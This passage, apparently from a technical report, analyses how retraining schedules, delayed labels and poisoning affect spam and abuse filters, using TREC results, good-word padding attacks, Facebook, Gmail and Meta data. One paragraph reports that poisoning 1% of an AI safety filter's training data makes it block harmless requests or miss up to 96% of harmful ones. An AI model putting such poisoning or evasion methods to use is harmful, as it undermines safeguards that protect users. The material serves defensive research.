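In 2026, researchers tested poisoning on several other kinds of filter that learn from changing attacks. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) followed detectors of malicious Android apps through 30 months of monthly updates. These detectors classify an app by its features, such as the permissions it requests, much as a simple spam filter classifies a message by its words. Each month, the researchers added the 400 apps that a detector had classified with the least confidence to its training data, with correct labels.

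In one part of the study, the attacker added harmless code to every malicious app, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the detectors' training data. This resembles a spammer padding messages with harmless text, and users correctly reporting those messages as spam. Herzog and colleagues built a detector called MalSets that scores each app by the strongest evidence found in it, so adding harmless features can never lower the score. None of their five attack methods ever got past it, and under attack it had the best combination of precision and recall of all the detectors.

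The design is much like the spam filter by Jorgensen and colleagues that judged each part of a message separately. It assumes that the attacker only adds material, whereas spammers can also delete or reword theirs. All the detectors updated monthly, so the study doesn't compare update intervals, but its data changed fast. In the test period, 85% of the apps' distinct features had never occurred in the first year's training data.

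Operators of filters that retrain periodically often add a drift detector, which signals when new items no longer resemble the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked drift detectors together with malware classifiers and found that the attacks worked differently on the two. An operator who relies on a drift signal to decide when to retrain should therefore test the detector separately from the classifier.

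In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a safety filter that operators of AI systems retrain quickly on new attacks. They found that poisoning 1% of the training data could make the filter block up to 100% of certain harmless requests or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. The damage appeared after a single round of retraining, so longer gaps between rounds would only have postponed it.

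### What a wait before release can catch

An operator can make time to check new filters by delaying their release instead of retraining less often. If the operator retrains daily and holds each new version for two days, a version trained on a new campaign goes into service two and a half days after the campaign starts, on average. Weekly retraining with immediate release takes a day longer on average and leaves no time for checks. But daily retraining produces seven versions a week to check instead of one. A longer interval saves a lot of work if people do the checking, but this matters much less if the checks are automatic.

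The extra time is useful only if the poisoning leaves signs the operator can detect. A dictionary attack visibly disrupts legitimate mail, and a flood of one-word messages is obvious from its volume. To detect gradual poisoning, the operator can compare the new version with a much older one. At 5% a week, the traffic in the network experiment would grow by 63% in ten weeks. But legitimate traffic can also change a lot in that time, so the comparison may raise false alarms.

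When poisoning targets a single future message, delaying the release of the retrained filter helps if the message arrives before the release. If the message arrives later, the operator may see nothing unusual, however long the review takes. The operator may also miss a trigger set for a date after the release.

Long intervals make dated triggers easier to use. If a model stays in use for a month, the attacker can set the trigger for any date in that month after the checks are over, but if the operator replaces the model every day, the trigger has to work on one specific day or the attacker has to poison many versions. Kaspersky's experiment covered only one release, so it didn't test whether a trigger dated a year ahead would survive later retraining. With weekly retraining on the latest four weeks of mail, poison sent only once would drop out of the training data within about five weeks,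 long before the trigger date.

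## Tests of what late learning costs

Researchers have partly measured how much slow retraining harms spam filters. They first attacked a filter before and after a single retraining, and later gave filters the correct labels late or not at all.

### One retraining against added good words

Lowd and Meek used their two active attacks to compile lists of 1,000 good words, then padded spam with those words. They added random words from a list to each message, one at a time, until the filter delivered it. If the filter still blocked a message after 100 added words, they used the original version. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked than it did without an attack.

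| Filter | Cheaper attack | Expensive attack | Cheaper attack, after retraining | Expensive attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 62.5% less | 87.2% less | no loss | no loss |
| Maximum entropy | 99.8% less | 99.9% less | no loss | 0.15% less |

If a filter normally blocks 95 of every 100 spam messages, the easier attack would leave naive Bayes blocking about 36 and maximum entropy fewer than one. After retraining, three of the four combinations of filter and attack blocked slightly more spam than the original filter had without any attack. The attacks had weakened maximum entropy more, but it recovered just as well, so Lowd and Meek suggested that it depends more on frequent retraining.

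To retrain the filters, Lowd and Meek randomly divided their 10,000 test messages into two halves, padded the spam in one half, and added that half to the original 500,000 training messages with correct labels. They then tested the filters on the other half. Since the 5,000 new messages made up only 1% of the training set, they duplicated them. They tried between one and 100 copies, at which point the new messages count as much as all the old ones, and kept the number that gave the best results.

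This extra weight would also help a poisoner. If 1% of the new messages are poisoned, the poison makes up 0.01% of the training set without duplication and 0.5% with 100 copies of each new message. To make the filter forget old good words quickly, an operator has to let it learn quickly from recent mail, including any poisoned messages.

Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and its design favoured the filter. Both halves of the test mail came from the same eight days, so the retrained filter had learned from mail as recent as the mail it had to classify. They chose the number of copies using results on test data. They also tested only one retraining, so the experiment didn't show whether an operator can retrain faster than spammers find new word lists, which was Lowd and Meek's condition for success.

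### Labels that arrive days late

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007 by giving them mail in date order. In the basic test, a filter received the correct label immediately after classifying each message. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a second test, in which the filter had to classify a number of messages before it received their labels. The delays were random and averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days' mail. For a filter that learns from every label, this is much like retraining every few days.

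Cormack, who coordinated the tests, measured the chance that a filter would give a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. An error of 0.05% means the filter ranks one pair in 2,000 wrongly. The table shows this error for OSBF-Lua, an open-source filter that was arguably the best in the 2006 tests. The last column gives the median increase for the best filters from the nine participating groups.

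| Mail | Messages | OSBF-Lua, immediate labels | OSBF-Lua, late labels | Typical increase, nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, English | 37,822 | 0.054% | 0.167% | 2.0 times |
| Public, Chinese | 64,620 | 0.004% | 0.067% | 3.4 times |
| Private mailbox "MrX2" | 49,174 | 0.036% | 0.065% | 1.3 times |
| Private mailbox "SB2" | 11,969 | 0.130% | 0.369% | 2.0 times |

The private mailboxes are the better evidence because the dates in the public collections were partly artificial. For the English collection, the organisers gathered most of the spam in May 2006 and changed its headers to match the dates of legitimate mail they had found on the web, so the order of that spam is weak evidence of how spam changes over time. In the private mailboxes, a delay of a few days typically raised the error by a third in one mailbox and doubled it in the other. Four filters did better with late labels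 on MrX2, though part of that improvement may be chance.

The delay also changed which filter was best. On the English mail with immediate labels, OSBF-Lua made less than half as many errors as the best filter from Humboldt University in Berlin. With late labels, the Humboldt filter was ahead, because its error rose only from 0.131% to 0.142%. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, noted that the Humboldt team had trained its filter extensively before the test. A filter trained extensively beforehand apparently loses less when labels come late. Filters built on large language models may have the same advantage, but the 2006 test predates them.

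Cormack also concluded that the new mail was no harder to filter than the previous year's, although spam had risen by about half in one private mailbox and tripled in the other. Filters that kept learning were keeping up with spammers, at least in these mailboxes.

### Eleven weeks without new labels

The 2007 test was more extreme. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam) describes 75,419 messages, all the mail delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. The messages' dates were real. In the test with "delayed" labels, the filters received labels for the first 10,000 messages and none after that. If mail arrived at a steady rate, the labels covered the first twelve days and the filters then ran for eleven weeks without new ones. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2007), the test was meant to represent users who read their mail only occasionally and may not report the filter's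 errors.

Cormack entered his own filters from the University of Waterloo. With labels throughout, one of them blocked 80 of the 25,220 legitimate messages and delivered 39 of the 50,199 spam messages, according to the results sheet in NIST's *wat*. Without new labels after the first 10,000 messages, it blocked 160 legitimate messages and delivered 59 spam messages, according to NIST's sheet for the delayed test. Under the same change, another Waterloo filter went from blocking 70 legitimate messages to blocking 223, but delivered 62 spam messages, down from 80.

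Most of the additional errors were false positives. Legitimate mail changes too, and a filter trained on old data can misclassify unfamiliar mail as spam. An operator who counts only the spam that gets through will underestimate the harm from slow retraining.

Raising the threshold reduces these errors but lets more spam through. If the first Waterloo filter had been set to block only one legitimate message in 1,000, it would have missed 0.30% of spam (about 150 messages) with continuous labels and 1.58% (about 790) without them. That is a fivefold increase, but even after up to eleven weeks without learning, the filter would still have caught more than 98% of the spam.

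In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman report similar results for three versions of a support vector machine. On the public mail, the ranking error rose from about 0.01% to 0.02%. On a private collection of about 162,000 messages, 95% of them spam, it rose from 0.004–0.017% to 0.057–0.069%. They took this as evidence that spam had changed during the test.

That is only part of the explanation, because the filters without new labels also had far fewer examples to learn from. In another test, the filters could request up to 1,000 labels at any time, and used them for messages they could not classify confidently. One version had an error of 0.014% with these labels, which were spread over the whole period, compared with 0.023% with the first 10,000 labels and none later.

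The other two versions didn't use all their requests and did worse, with errors of 0.041% and 0.048%. When 1,000 labels were spread over randomly chosen messages, the error was about 3%. An operator who can't get everything labelled promptly would therefore do well to have people label the doubtful messages first. This depends on correct labels, so the filter can't label those messages itself.

Accuracy also depended on whose mail was labelled. In another test, the filters received labels only for the 30,388 messages addressed to one recipient. They had three times as many labels as in the delayed test and kept receiving them until the end, but their error was about four times as high. The error was 0.01% to 0.02% on that recipient's mail and 1.8% to 1.9% on everyone else's. Prompt reports from a few enthusiastic users may therefore be less useful to a large provider than slower reports from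 a wider range of people.

Even in 2007, a small operator had little reason to delay retraining to save computing time. Excluding the time needed to split messages into features, Sculley and Wachman's slowest version classified and learned from all 75,419 messages in 51 minutes, and the two faster ones took less than four minutes each. The filters updated only after misclassifying a message or classifying it without enough confidence. In earlier experiments, this had halved the computation needed for training without noticeably affecting the results. By skipping updates that teach the filter almost nothing, an operator can retrain less without making it react more slowly.

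Differences between such small errors call for some caution. A single German stock tip that looked like spam but was labelled "legitimate" caused a visible jump in the error curves of all three versions. Sculley and Wachman doubted that people agree well enough on what spam is for further improvements to be measurable. The mail is also almost twenty years old and predates spam written by language models, so the 2007 figures aren't estimates of how a current filter would perform.

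### How much of a campaign gets through first

None of these tests compared hourly, daily and weekly retraining, but a simple calculation can illustrate the difference. Suppose the operator retrains the filter every I hours, and a campaign starts at a random point in that interval and sends mail at a steady rate for L hours. Suppose also that the filter misses all of the campaign's mail until the next retraining and blocks all of it afterwards.

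If the interval is no longer than the campaign, the next retraining comes after I/2 hours on average. If the interval is longer, the retraining falls within the campaign with a probability of L/I, and on average half of the mail has gone out by then. Otherwise the whole campaign gets through. The expected share sent before the filter retrains is therefore

I/(2L) if I ≤ L

1 − L/(2I) if I > L

| Length of campaign | Hourly retraining | Daily | Weekly | Every 30 days |
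|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 4% | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 days | 0.7% | 17% | 79% | 95% |
| 2 weeks | 0.1% | 4% | 25% | 77% |

Slowing retraining lets through the most additional spam when the interval is close to the length of the campaigns. Against twelve-hour campaigns, going from hourly to daily retraining lets through another 71% of the mail, but going from daily to weekly adds only 21%, because most of it was already getting through. Against three-day campaigns, the larger increase comes from going from daily to weekly. An operator needs to know how long campaigns last before choosing an interval, and measurements from large filters are a better guide to that than these examples.

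Assuming a steady sending rate underestimates how much spam gets through when a campaign sends more of its mail early. If a twelve-hour campaign sends half its mail in the first hour, hourly retraining lets through 25% of it on average, compared with 4% at a steady rate.

Late labels add to the loss, since a retraining can't help until the training set contains labelled copies of the new spam. If labels take d hours to arrive, the first d hours of the campaign get through whatever the schedule. The formula above then applies to the remaining L − d hours. For a twelve-hour campaign, this gives:

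| Delay before labels arrive | Hourly retraining | Daily | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 75% | 96% |
| 3 hours | 29% | 86% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 54% | 94% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A six-hour delay makes an operator who retrains hourly miss half of the campaign, but it makes almost no difference to one who retrains weekly. Time spent on release checks has the same effect as time spent waiting for labels, so careful checking harms a filter that is retrained often much more than one that is retrained rarely.

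The filters in the TREC tests caught nearly all the spam, even though their labels came days late or never. By the calculation above, they should have missed every twelve-hour campaign. Most new campaigns evidently looked enough like old ones for the filters to recognise them. The exposure figures apply only to spam that the filter can't recognise without retraining, so they have to be multiplied by the share of spam that is of this kind.

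The next table does this for twelve-hour campaigns with no label delay. The first row assumes that the filter misses 2% of spam, a little more than the Waterloo filter missed after it stopped learning. The other rows assume that every campaign uses a new word list as effective as those in Lowd and Meek's less demanding attack.

| Kind of spam | Share missed until retraining | Hourly | Daily | Weekly |
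|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new spam | 2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Good words against naive Bayes | 63% | 3% | 47% | 60% |
| Good words against maximum entropy | 99.8% | 4% | 75% | 96% |

The rows differ so much because the researchers tested different kinds of spam. The TREC filters classified recorded mail, whose senders had never seen the filters and couldn't react to their decisions. Lowd and Meek designed their padding to beat the filter they tested it on. Weekly retraining may be good enough against spammers who ignore a particular filter but disastrous against those who study it. A large provider with a shared filter has to expect spammers to study it.

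### How long an evasion stays useful

Slow retraining also makes it more worthwhile to study a filter. Suppose that a spammer starts using a new word list just after a retraining, and that the next retraining makes the list worthless. The list then lasts for one whole interval. In Lowd and Meek's cheaper attack on naive Bayes, finding a list took 3,083 queries on average. To have a working list at all times, the spammer would need this many queries a day:

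| Retraining | Spammer sees every answer | Spammer sees one answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 74,000 | 740,000 |
| Daily | 3,083 | 30,830 |
| Weekly | 440 | 4,404 |
| Every 30 days | 103 | 1,028 |

Hiding nine in ten answers means an attack needs ten times as many queries, but retraining weekly instead of daily cuts the number needed by a factor of seven. With both changes, the attack needs only 43% more queries than it would with daily retraining and nothing hidden. If the filter hides the same share of answers but retrains every 30 days, the attack needs only a third as many queries as it would with daily retraining and nothing hidden. The less often a filter retrains, the more of its decisions it has to hide to keep the attack equally difficult.

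An operator gains little from retraining more often than labels arrive. If users take six hours to report new spam, a list lasts at least six hours even with hourly retraining, so the spammer needs about four lists a day instead of 24.

Retraining doesn't necessarily spoil the whole list, since good words that no spammer has used yet keep their weight. Lowd and Meek drew their padding at random from all 1,000 words, which exposed the entire list to the filter. A spammer who used 100 of the words at a time could keep 900 in reserve through the next retraining. The queries in the table would then supply enough words for several retraining intervals instead of one. The experiment didn't test such a spammer, which seems the most important case for judging how well frequent retraining works.

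Language models have made it even easier to disguise spam. The 2025 rewriting attacks allowed eight rounds of answers from the filter, so even if the filter retrained every hour, a spammer would need only 192 queries a day to keep rewriting one advertisement. Retraining faster than spammers could find new word lists was a plausible goal in 2005, but retraining faster than a language model can rephrase a message probably isn't. Each retraining may still teach the filter something about the sales pitch that survives the rewriting.

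Some evasions keep working however often the filter is retrained. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, argued that spammers had largely stopped trying to distort the filter's statistics and were attacking the parser, the part of a filter that splits a message into words. The programmer writes the parser's rules, and they are the same in every copy of the software. By trial and error, a spammer can find a way to write a word so that the parser splits it up or misses it. Retraining doesn't change these rules, only the weights of the words the parser finds.

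Zdziarski's remedy was to let the filter learn those rules too. His parser tracks which characters appear in informative words and which appear mainly in uninformative ones, and uses the second group of characters as separators. In one example, it reduced "High", "H-IGH" and a version with the H drawn in punctuation marks to the same fragment, "igh", which had occurred in 105 spam messages and two legitimate ones. The article gives several such examples but no error rates.

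Sculley and Wachman avoided the problem differently, by using every string of four consecutive characters as a feature instead of whole words. "Mortgage" and "m0rtgage" are different words, but three of their five four-character strings are the same. Such a filter can recognise part of a disguised word before anyone has reported it, so retraining it late does less harm.

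## Reports from operators of large filters

Large filters in service face senders who react to them, unlike the filters in the TREC tests, and a few operators have described what happens. Google has also published figures on how long campaigns last. However, companies choose what to publish and seldom compare a defence with a control group, so their reports are usually better evidence of attackers' tactics than of which defences work.

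### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that protected Facebook from spam, phishing and fake accounts. The software made 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote. Stein, Chen and Mangla divide the contest with an attacker into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely.

| Phase | What happens | What the defender wants | How |
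|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The system hasn't noticed the attack | Shorten it | Better user reports, detection of unusual activity |
| Detect | The system has noticed but is still preparing its response | Shorten it | Faster training and release of models |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Lengthen it | Hide the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around | Lengthen it | Use features that are expensive to change |

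The Attack and Detect phases together make up the adaptation delay. Detect includes the time needed to train and deploy a model, so rate-limited retraining would lengthen it. Feedback suppression lengthens the Defence phase. Stein and colleagues therefore wanted to hide responses but train as fast as possible. Attackers tried to manipulate user reports, and Facebook countered this with rate limits and by tracking each reporter's reputation.

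An early phishing attack shows how the cycle works. The attackers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook filtered them by their text. When the attackers disguised the text with punctuation, formatting codes and images, Facebook turned to spam reports and the senders' IP addresses. The attackers then had to send through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world, and getting new IP addresses cost them money, while changing the punctuation had been free.

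The phases can partly compensate for one another. Suppose that Attack and Detect last eight hours in total, Defence four and Mutate twelve. The attack then gets through for a third of each 24-hour cycle. Hiding the response for another 16 hours reduces this to a fifth, but so does shortening the first two phases by a total of only four hours.

Speed matters even more if an attack grows. Stein and colleagues charted a phishing attack that began with a few stolen accounts and gained more as victims gave away their passwords. Facebook's system detected it in the eighth hour. If such an attack doubles every hour, it sends 17 times as many messages in eight hours as in four. Email spammers can usually send to their whole list from the start, so Facebook had a stronger reason to hurry than most email providers. Stein and colleagues noted that people check their email only at intervals, which gives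 an email filter more time.

### Messages that only the sender could see

To lengthen the Defence phase, Facebook left phishing messages visible to the suspected account that sent them but hid them from everyone else. An attacker who checked from that account would conclude that the attack was still working.

An attacker can detect the hidden response by also controlling an account that should have received the message. That wouldn't have been difficult, since attackers were creating fake accounts by script and by hand. Many of Facebook's other responses were visible, such as blocking actions, demanding proof of identity, disabling fake accounts and returning stolen ones to their owners. Stein and colleagues gave no figures on how much longer attackers took to react when the response was hidden.

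Email hides some filter decisions by default, because senders normally keep a copy of what they send. If the receiving provider accepts a message and then files it as spam, the sender sees nothing wrong. The same is true for an honest sender whose message the filter misclassifies.

### A rougher filter today

Stein and colleagues preferred to respond to an attack today with a 2% false positive rate, when it affected 1,000 users, than to wait until tomorrow for a 1% rate, when it would affect 100,000. They also argued against waiting because attacks change in the meantime, which makes the training data less relevant, and because perfecting one classifier takes time away from other attacks.

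Whether the preference is right depends on how much legitimate activity the classifier checks. Waiting a day exposes 99,000 more users but avoids wrongly blocking one in every 100 legitimate messages. If one wrongly blocked message is as bad as one exposed user, acting today is better if the classifier checks fewer than 9.9 million legitimate messages that day. Facebook users posted or changed something about five billion times a day. If the rougher classifier had checked all of these actions, it would have blocked up to 50 million more legitimate ones a day than the better classifier.

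Facebook could avoid this by applying a classifier narrowly. One rule in the paper sends a message to the spam folder only if it contains a link and two models give high enough scores, one for the sender being fake and one for the link being bad. An email operator can likewise release a rough model quickly if it applies only to mail that resembles the new campaign, but a model applied to all mail needs a slower, more careful release.

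### False reports to Gmail

According to Bursztein, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Counts of such poisoning attempts against working filters are rare. Bursztein didn't say how many false reports each attempt involved or whether any of them changed what Gmail delivered.

The count alone helps in judging a retraining schedule. If the attempts were evenly spaced over two or three months, a new one started every two or three weeks. With monthly retraining, every month's training mail would have included at least one attempt, so the operator would have to keep the false reports out rather than wait for a month without them.

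Bursztein mainly advised operators to prevent any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each additional report from the same user less weight. Suppose a spammer has 10,000 accounts and each reports 500 messages as legitimate. A cap of five per account reduces the five million false examples to 50,000. If instead a user's second report counts half, the third a third, and so on, each account's 500 reports count as much as 6.8 full ones.

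The cap should apply to a fixed period. If it applies to each training run and the filter trains only on new mail, an account can contribute 24 times as many examples a day under hourly retraining as under daily. The cap probably reduces accuracy only slightly when it limits honest users who report a lot of mail, since one recipient's labels were much less useful to the TREC filters for classifying other people's mail than their own.

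Bursztein advised against returning detailed error codes or confidence values, to make probing harder. If the four-word filter returned its scores, a spammer could learn that "thanks" lowers a score by 0.8 by adding it to any message with a known score, even one far above the threshold.

Bursztein also recommended limiting how many tests a sender can run from one account or IP address. These limits had led to a busy black market in accounts and addresses. Spammers need accounts both to file false reports and to test messages, so the price of an account affects the cost of both attacks.

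### How long campaigns last

Google has published two sets of figures on how long campaigns of dangerous mail last, but neither covers ordinary advertising. Bursztein and Oliveira (2019) reported the first set in *Deconstructing the phishing campaigns that target Gmail users*. Bulk phishing campaigns, which target thousands of people, lasted 13 hours, and "boutique" campaigns, written by hand for a few dozen people or organisations, lasted seven minutes.

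In the second report, *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) analysed 1.2 billion messages that Gmail had flagged from April to August 2020, and grouped similar ones into campaigns.

| | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Number of campaigns | 406,002 | 1,724,160 |
| Duration | Median three days or less; 80% under a week | 89% lasted one day |
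| Campaigns with fewer than 1,000 emails | 91% | 99% |
| Share of emails sent by the largest 10% of campaigns | 76% | 61% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Simoiu and colleagues counted the days on which a campaign was active, and tracked only campaigns that reached at least 50 users in a week, which excludes most boutique campaigns. The researchers' median also gives a campaign of 200 emails the same weight as one of two million. The largest tenth of campaigns sent most of the phishing mail, so their length matters most for estimating how much spam gets through.

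By the earlier exposure calculation, a 13-hour campaign that the filter can't recognise gets 4% of its mail through with hourly retraining, 73% with daily and 96% with weekly. For a seven-minute campaign, even hourly retraining lets 94% through. No realistic schedule is fast enough for boutique phishing, so the filter has to recognise it from earlier examples or use information other than the text.

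The observed campaign lengths also depend on the filter. Simoiu and colleagues thought campaigns were short because attackers kept reconfiguring them to evade detection. If Gmail had learned more slowly, attackers would have had less reason to change them, and the same campaigns might have run for weeks. An operator who slows retraining therefore can't assume that campaigns will stay as short as those Google measured.

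Google also reported that Gmail blocked more than 100 million phishing emails a day in 2019, and that 68% of them were new variations (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019, *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them*). An exact list of one day's phishing messages would therefore have matched at most about a third of the next day's. But most of the changes were small. Bursztein explains in *#BHUSA*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on the pair's conference talk, that attackers had only tweaked the messages so that they weren't exactly the same.

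The 68% were all messages that Gmail blocked, so its filter had recognised them, new or not. The figure doesn't show how many of them a week-old model would have caught, or how many other new variations got through, so it doesn't prove that a filter has to learn every day.

The amount of dangerous mail can change even faster than its wording. Before 20 July 2020, Gmail flagged fewer than 500,000 malware emails a week. Then Emotet, a botnet that spreads malware through infected documents, became active again, and the weekly total peaked at 224 million. A filter trained only on the previous month's mail would have had few examples to learn from. One also trained on older mail might have had examples from Emotet's earlier campaigns, because the malware had been active on and off, in different variants, since 2014.

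Simoiu and colleagues cautioned that Gmail's errors could bias all these results. The data exclude campaigns that the filter missed completely, which are the ones where slow learning does the most harm. They also warned against applying the results outside the COVID-19 pandemic.

### A controlled test of responses

Facebook could measure the effect of its 2011 system by withholding responses from a small group, but Stein and colleagues published no results from such tests. Meta, which now owns Facebook and Instagram, has since published some. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested a system that chooses how to respond to a suspicious account. They tested it against scraping, the automated collection of users' data, so the results don't measure its effect on spam.

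The system uses reinforcement learning: it tries different actions and learns from the results which work best. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much scraping would follow each possible response and how much that response would put off an honest user. The responses include a warning, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for programs), a code sent by text message, ending the login session and disabling the account. The system retrains daily and gives recent data more weight. It also keeps trying responses that don't currently look best, because attackers may have learned to get around the one that does.

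In late 2023, the researchers randomly divided suspicious accounts on both Instagram and Facebook into two groups of about half a million. The new system responded to one group and the existing rules responded to the other. Over two weeks, scraping was 59% lower with the new system on Instagram and 4.5% lower on Facebook. Honest use didn't fall significantly on either network.

The difference between 59% and 4.5% is due more to the old rules than to the new system. Instagram's old rule disabled any account with a high enough suspicion score, while Facebook's also considered the account's age and history. Wilson and colleagues had also spent more effort on the Instagram version. Reporting only the 59% would have misled readers about how much such a system adds to a well-developed filter.

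Attackers also adapted in another test. In March and April 2023, the researchers added a warning that suspicious Instagram accounts had to acknowledge before they could continue. In a controlled comparison, this reduced scraping by 15%, and the system chose the warning 13% of the time. A month after the researchers extended it to more accounts, the system was choosing it only 4% of the time, because some scrapers were resuming almost immediately after seeing it.

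The warning was useful for a few weeks, and the system detected its decline without anyone changing the rules. Average scraping still fell by 24% between early April and early May. That figure compares two dates instead of two groups, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The test also doesn't show whether a hidden response would have lasted longer, because account holders could see every response except doing nothing.

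Daily retraining didn't always make the system adapt within days. When a bug left honest users stuck in an identity check, the system stopped using the check two days after engineers noticed the bug. But when the researchers gave the Facebook version a new response, its choices fluctuated until about the 31st day. The new response eventually reduced automated requests by 3%. A system that learns from the results of its actions has to wait for those results, however often it retrains. Wilson and colleagues found frequent updates necessary in practice, but they didn't compare daily retraining with a slower schedule.

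### Faster attacks in 2026

Attackers now work faster than they did in any of these studies. On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models. The officials said the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheap to run, but they found no new methods.

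In September, one of the same officials, Dave Chismon, had warned that such attacks would grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. Martin (2026) noted at the time, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that no large rise in attacks had yet followed the summer's record number of software patches. The November report suggests that the rise was just beginning.

These reports cover break-ins to computer networks and give no figures for spam, but they indicate how short the Mutate phase can become. Johnson describes a case in which an attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If a spammer's agent can find a way around a filter as quickly, it could do so about 16 times a day, and a filter that retrains daily would still be using the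 same model for most of these changes.

Security analysts also told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new software for each target, which makes them harder to recognise by their tools. The equivalent in email is a message rewritten for each recipient, against which a rule that matches copies of one message is nearly useless. But the British officials pointed out that fast, large-scale operations produce a lot of traffic that defenders can detect. A filter that counts connections or messages from each source may detect an automated attack sooner than one that checks only the wording.

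### Fast blocking alongside slow learning

An operator who retrains slowly can still block new campaigns quickly by adding rules against those the trained model misses because they don't resemble past spam. Suppose an operator retrains the model weekly and it doesn't recognise a 13-hour campaign. If the operator adds a rule after an hour, about 8% of the campaign's mail gets through, compared with 96% without the rule.

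Facebook's system processed data at three speeds. The fastest part kept simple counts, such as how often users had posted a certain link in the past hour, and updated them within 10 to 15 milliseconds. The middle part took 5 to 10 seconds to calculate more complex features of links and IP addresses. The slowest part processed a whole day's activity, for example to count how many different users had posted a link. The quick counts shortened the Attack phase, and the slower calculations lengthened the Mutate phase because features drawn from more data were harder for attackers to adapt to.

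Blocklists are another fast method, but copies of them can go out of date within minutes. Google Chrome used to check websites against a list on the user's device that it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes. In 2024 Google therefore began checking sites against its central list in real time, and 9to5Google reported that the company expected to block 25% more phishing attempts.

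That gain is much smaller than one would expect from the ten-minute figure. If every site lasted ten minutes, attracted visitors at a steady rate and went straight onto the list, real-time checks would block 6 to 12 times as many visits as the old system. Presumably most visits went to sites that lasted much longer than the average, or Google needed several minutes to find a new site. Similarly, the seven-minute phishing campaigns probably make up a much larger share of campaigns than of mail.

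#### Removing mail after delivery

A provider can also remove a message after delivering it. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge, for example, moves messages out of the inbox if Microsoft later identifies them as spam, phishing or malware. The time until the recipient reads a message therefore matters as much as the time until delivery.

Suppose a 13-hour campaign sends mail at a steady rate and the provider identifies it after six hours. By then 46% of the mail has reached inboxes. If recipients open each message at a random time within a day of receiving it, they will have opened an eighth of those messages. If the provider then removes the unopened messages and blocks the rest of the campaign, recipients will have read about 6% of it. If the provider takes an hour to identify a seven-minute campaign, it is too late to block any of the messages, but it can still remove about 96% of them before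 anyone opens them.

Removing messages after delivery also delays the spammer's feedback. A spammer who checks a test mailbox right after sending finds the message in the inbox and may wrongly conclude that it got past the filter. The spammer has to check again later to find out whether it was removed. Kaspersky's quarantine instead holds suspicious mail before delivery.

#### Stalwart's schedule

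The Stalwart mail server is a modern example for a smaller operator. It retrains its classifier every 12 hours by default, according to the *Training* page of its documentation. It learns from messages that users move into or out of the Junk folder, examples that administrators upload, and messages it has classified with certainty. It won't train until it has at least 100 examples of spam and 100 of legitimate mail.

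With this schedule, an unrecognised 13-hour campaign gets 46% of its mail through before the next training run, even if users report it immediately. An administrator can shorten the interval or start a run at any time, and so can keep the normal schedule and retrain early when a large campaign arrives.

Each scheduled training run uses the new examples, but Stalwart also keeps a reserve of recent examples of both spam and legitimate mail. Users report spam much more often than they correct false positives, so without the reserve the model would drift towards treating everything as spam. The server stores examples for 180 days by default so that an administrator can retrain the model from them.

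### Poisoning the fast path

Fast rules act before anyone can examine the evidence carefully, which makes them attractive to attackers who want to block someone else's mail. Bursztein warned that attackers would turn any feedback system against legitimate users and content. Attackers already did this to harm competitors and take revenge. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

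If a provider automatically blocks a link once 50 recipients have reported it, an attacker with 50 accounts can block any company's link within minutes. Poisoning a trained filter so that it blocks the link would usually take more reports, because they would have to outweigh the legitimate mail that contains the link. The provider can make the rule safer by considering the proportion of recipients who report the link. If 100,000 people received the company's newsletter, 50 false reports would come from only 0.05% of them.

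An attacker can also put a rival's link in spam, which recipients will then report honestly. Dictionary spam similarly spoiled SpamBayes even though it was labelled correctly. Simply counting how often a link appears has a similar weakness, since a link that spreads very quickly may be spam, a popular news story or a rival's page that an attacker keeps posting. Bursztein advised checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence before penalising anyone. These checks take time, so the rule blocks real spam campaigns later.

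Giving trusted reporters more influence helps more against newly created accounts than against stolen ones. Stein and colleagues observed that stolen accounts were more valuable to attackers because they already had established trust, and that attackers used them more carefully. An attacker could save stolen accounts for a few important false reports.

Blocklists also create the opposite risk. If enough "not spam" reports remove a sender from the list, a spammer can submit false reports to get off it. Listing whole domains can also block a lot of legitimate mail, because when an attacker puts one phishing page on a hacked website, listing the domain blocks every legitimate message that links to the site.

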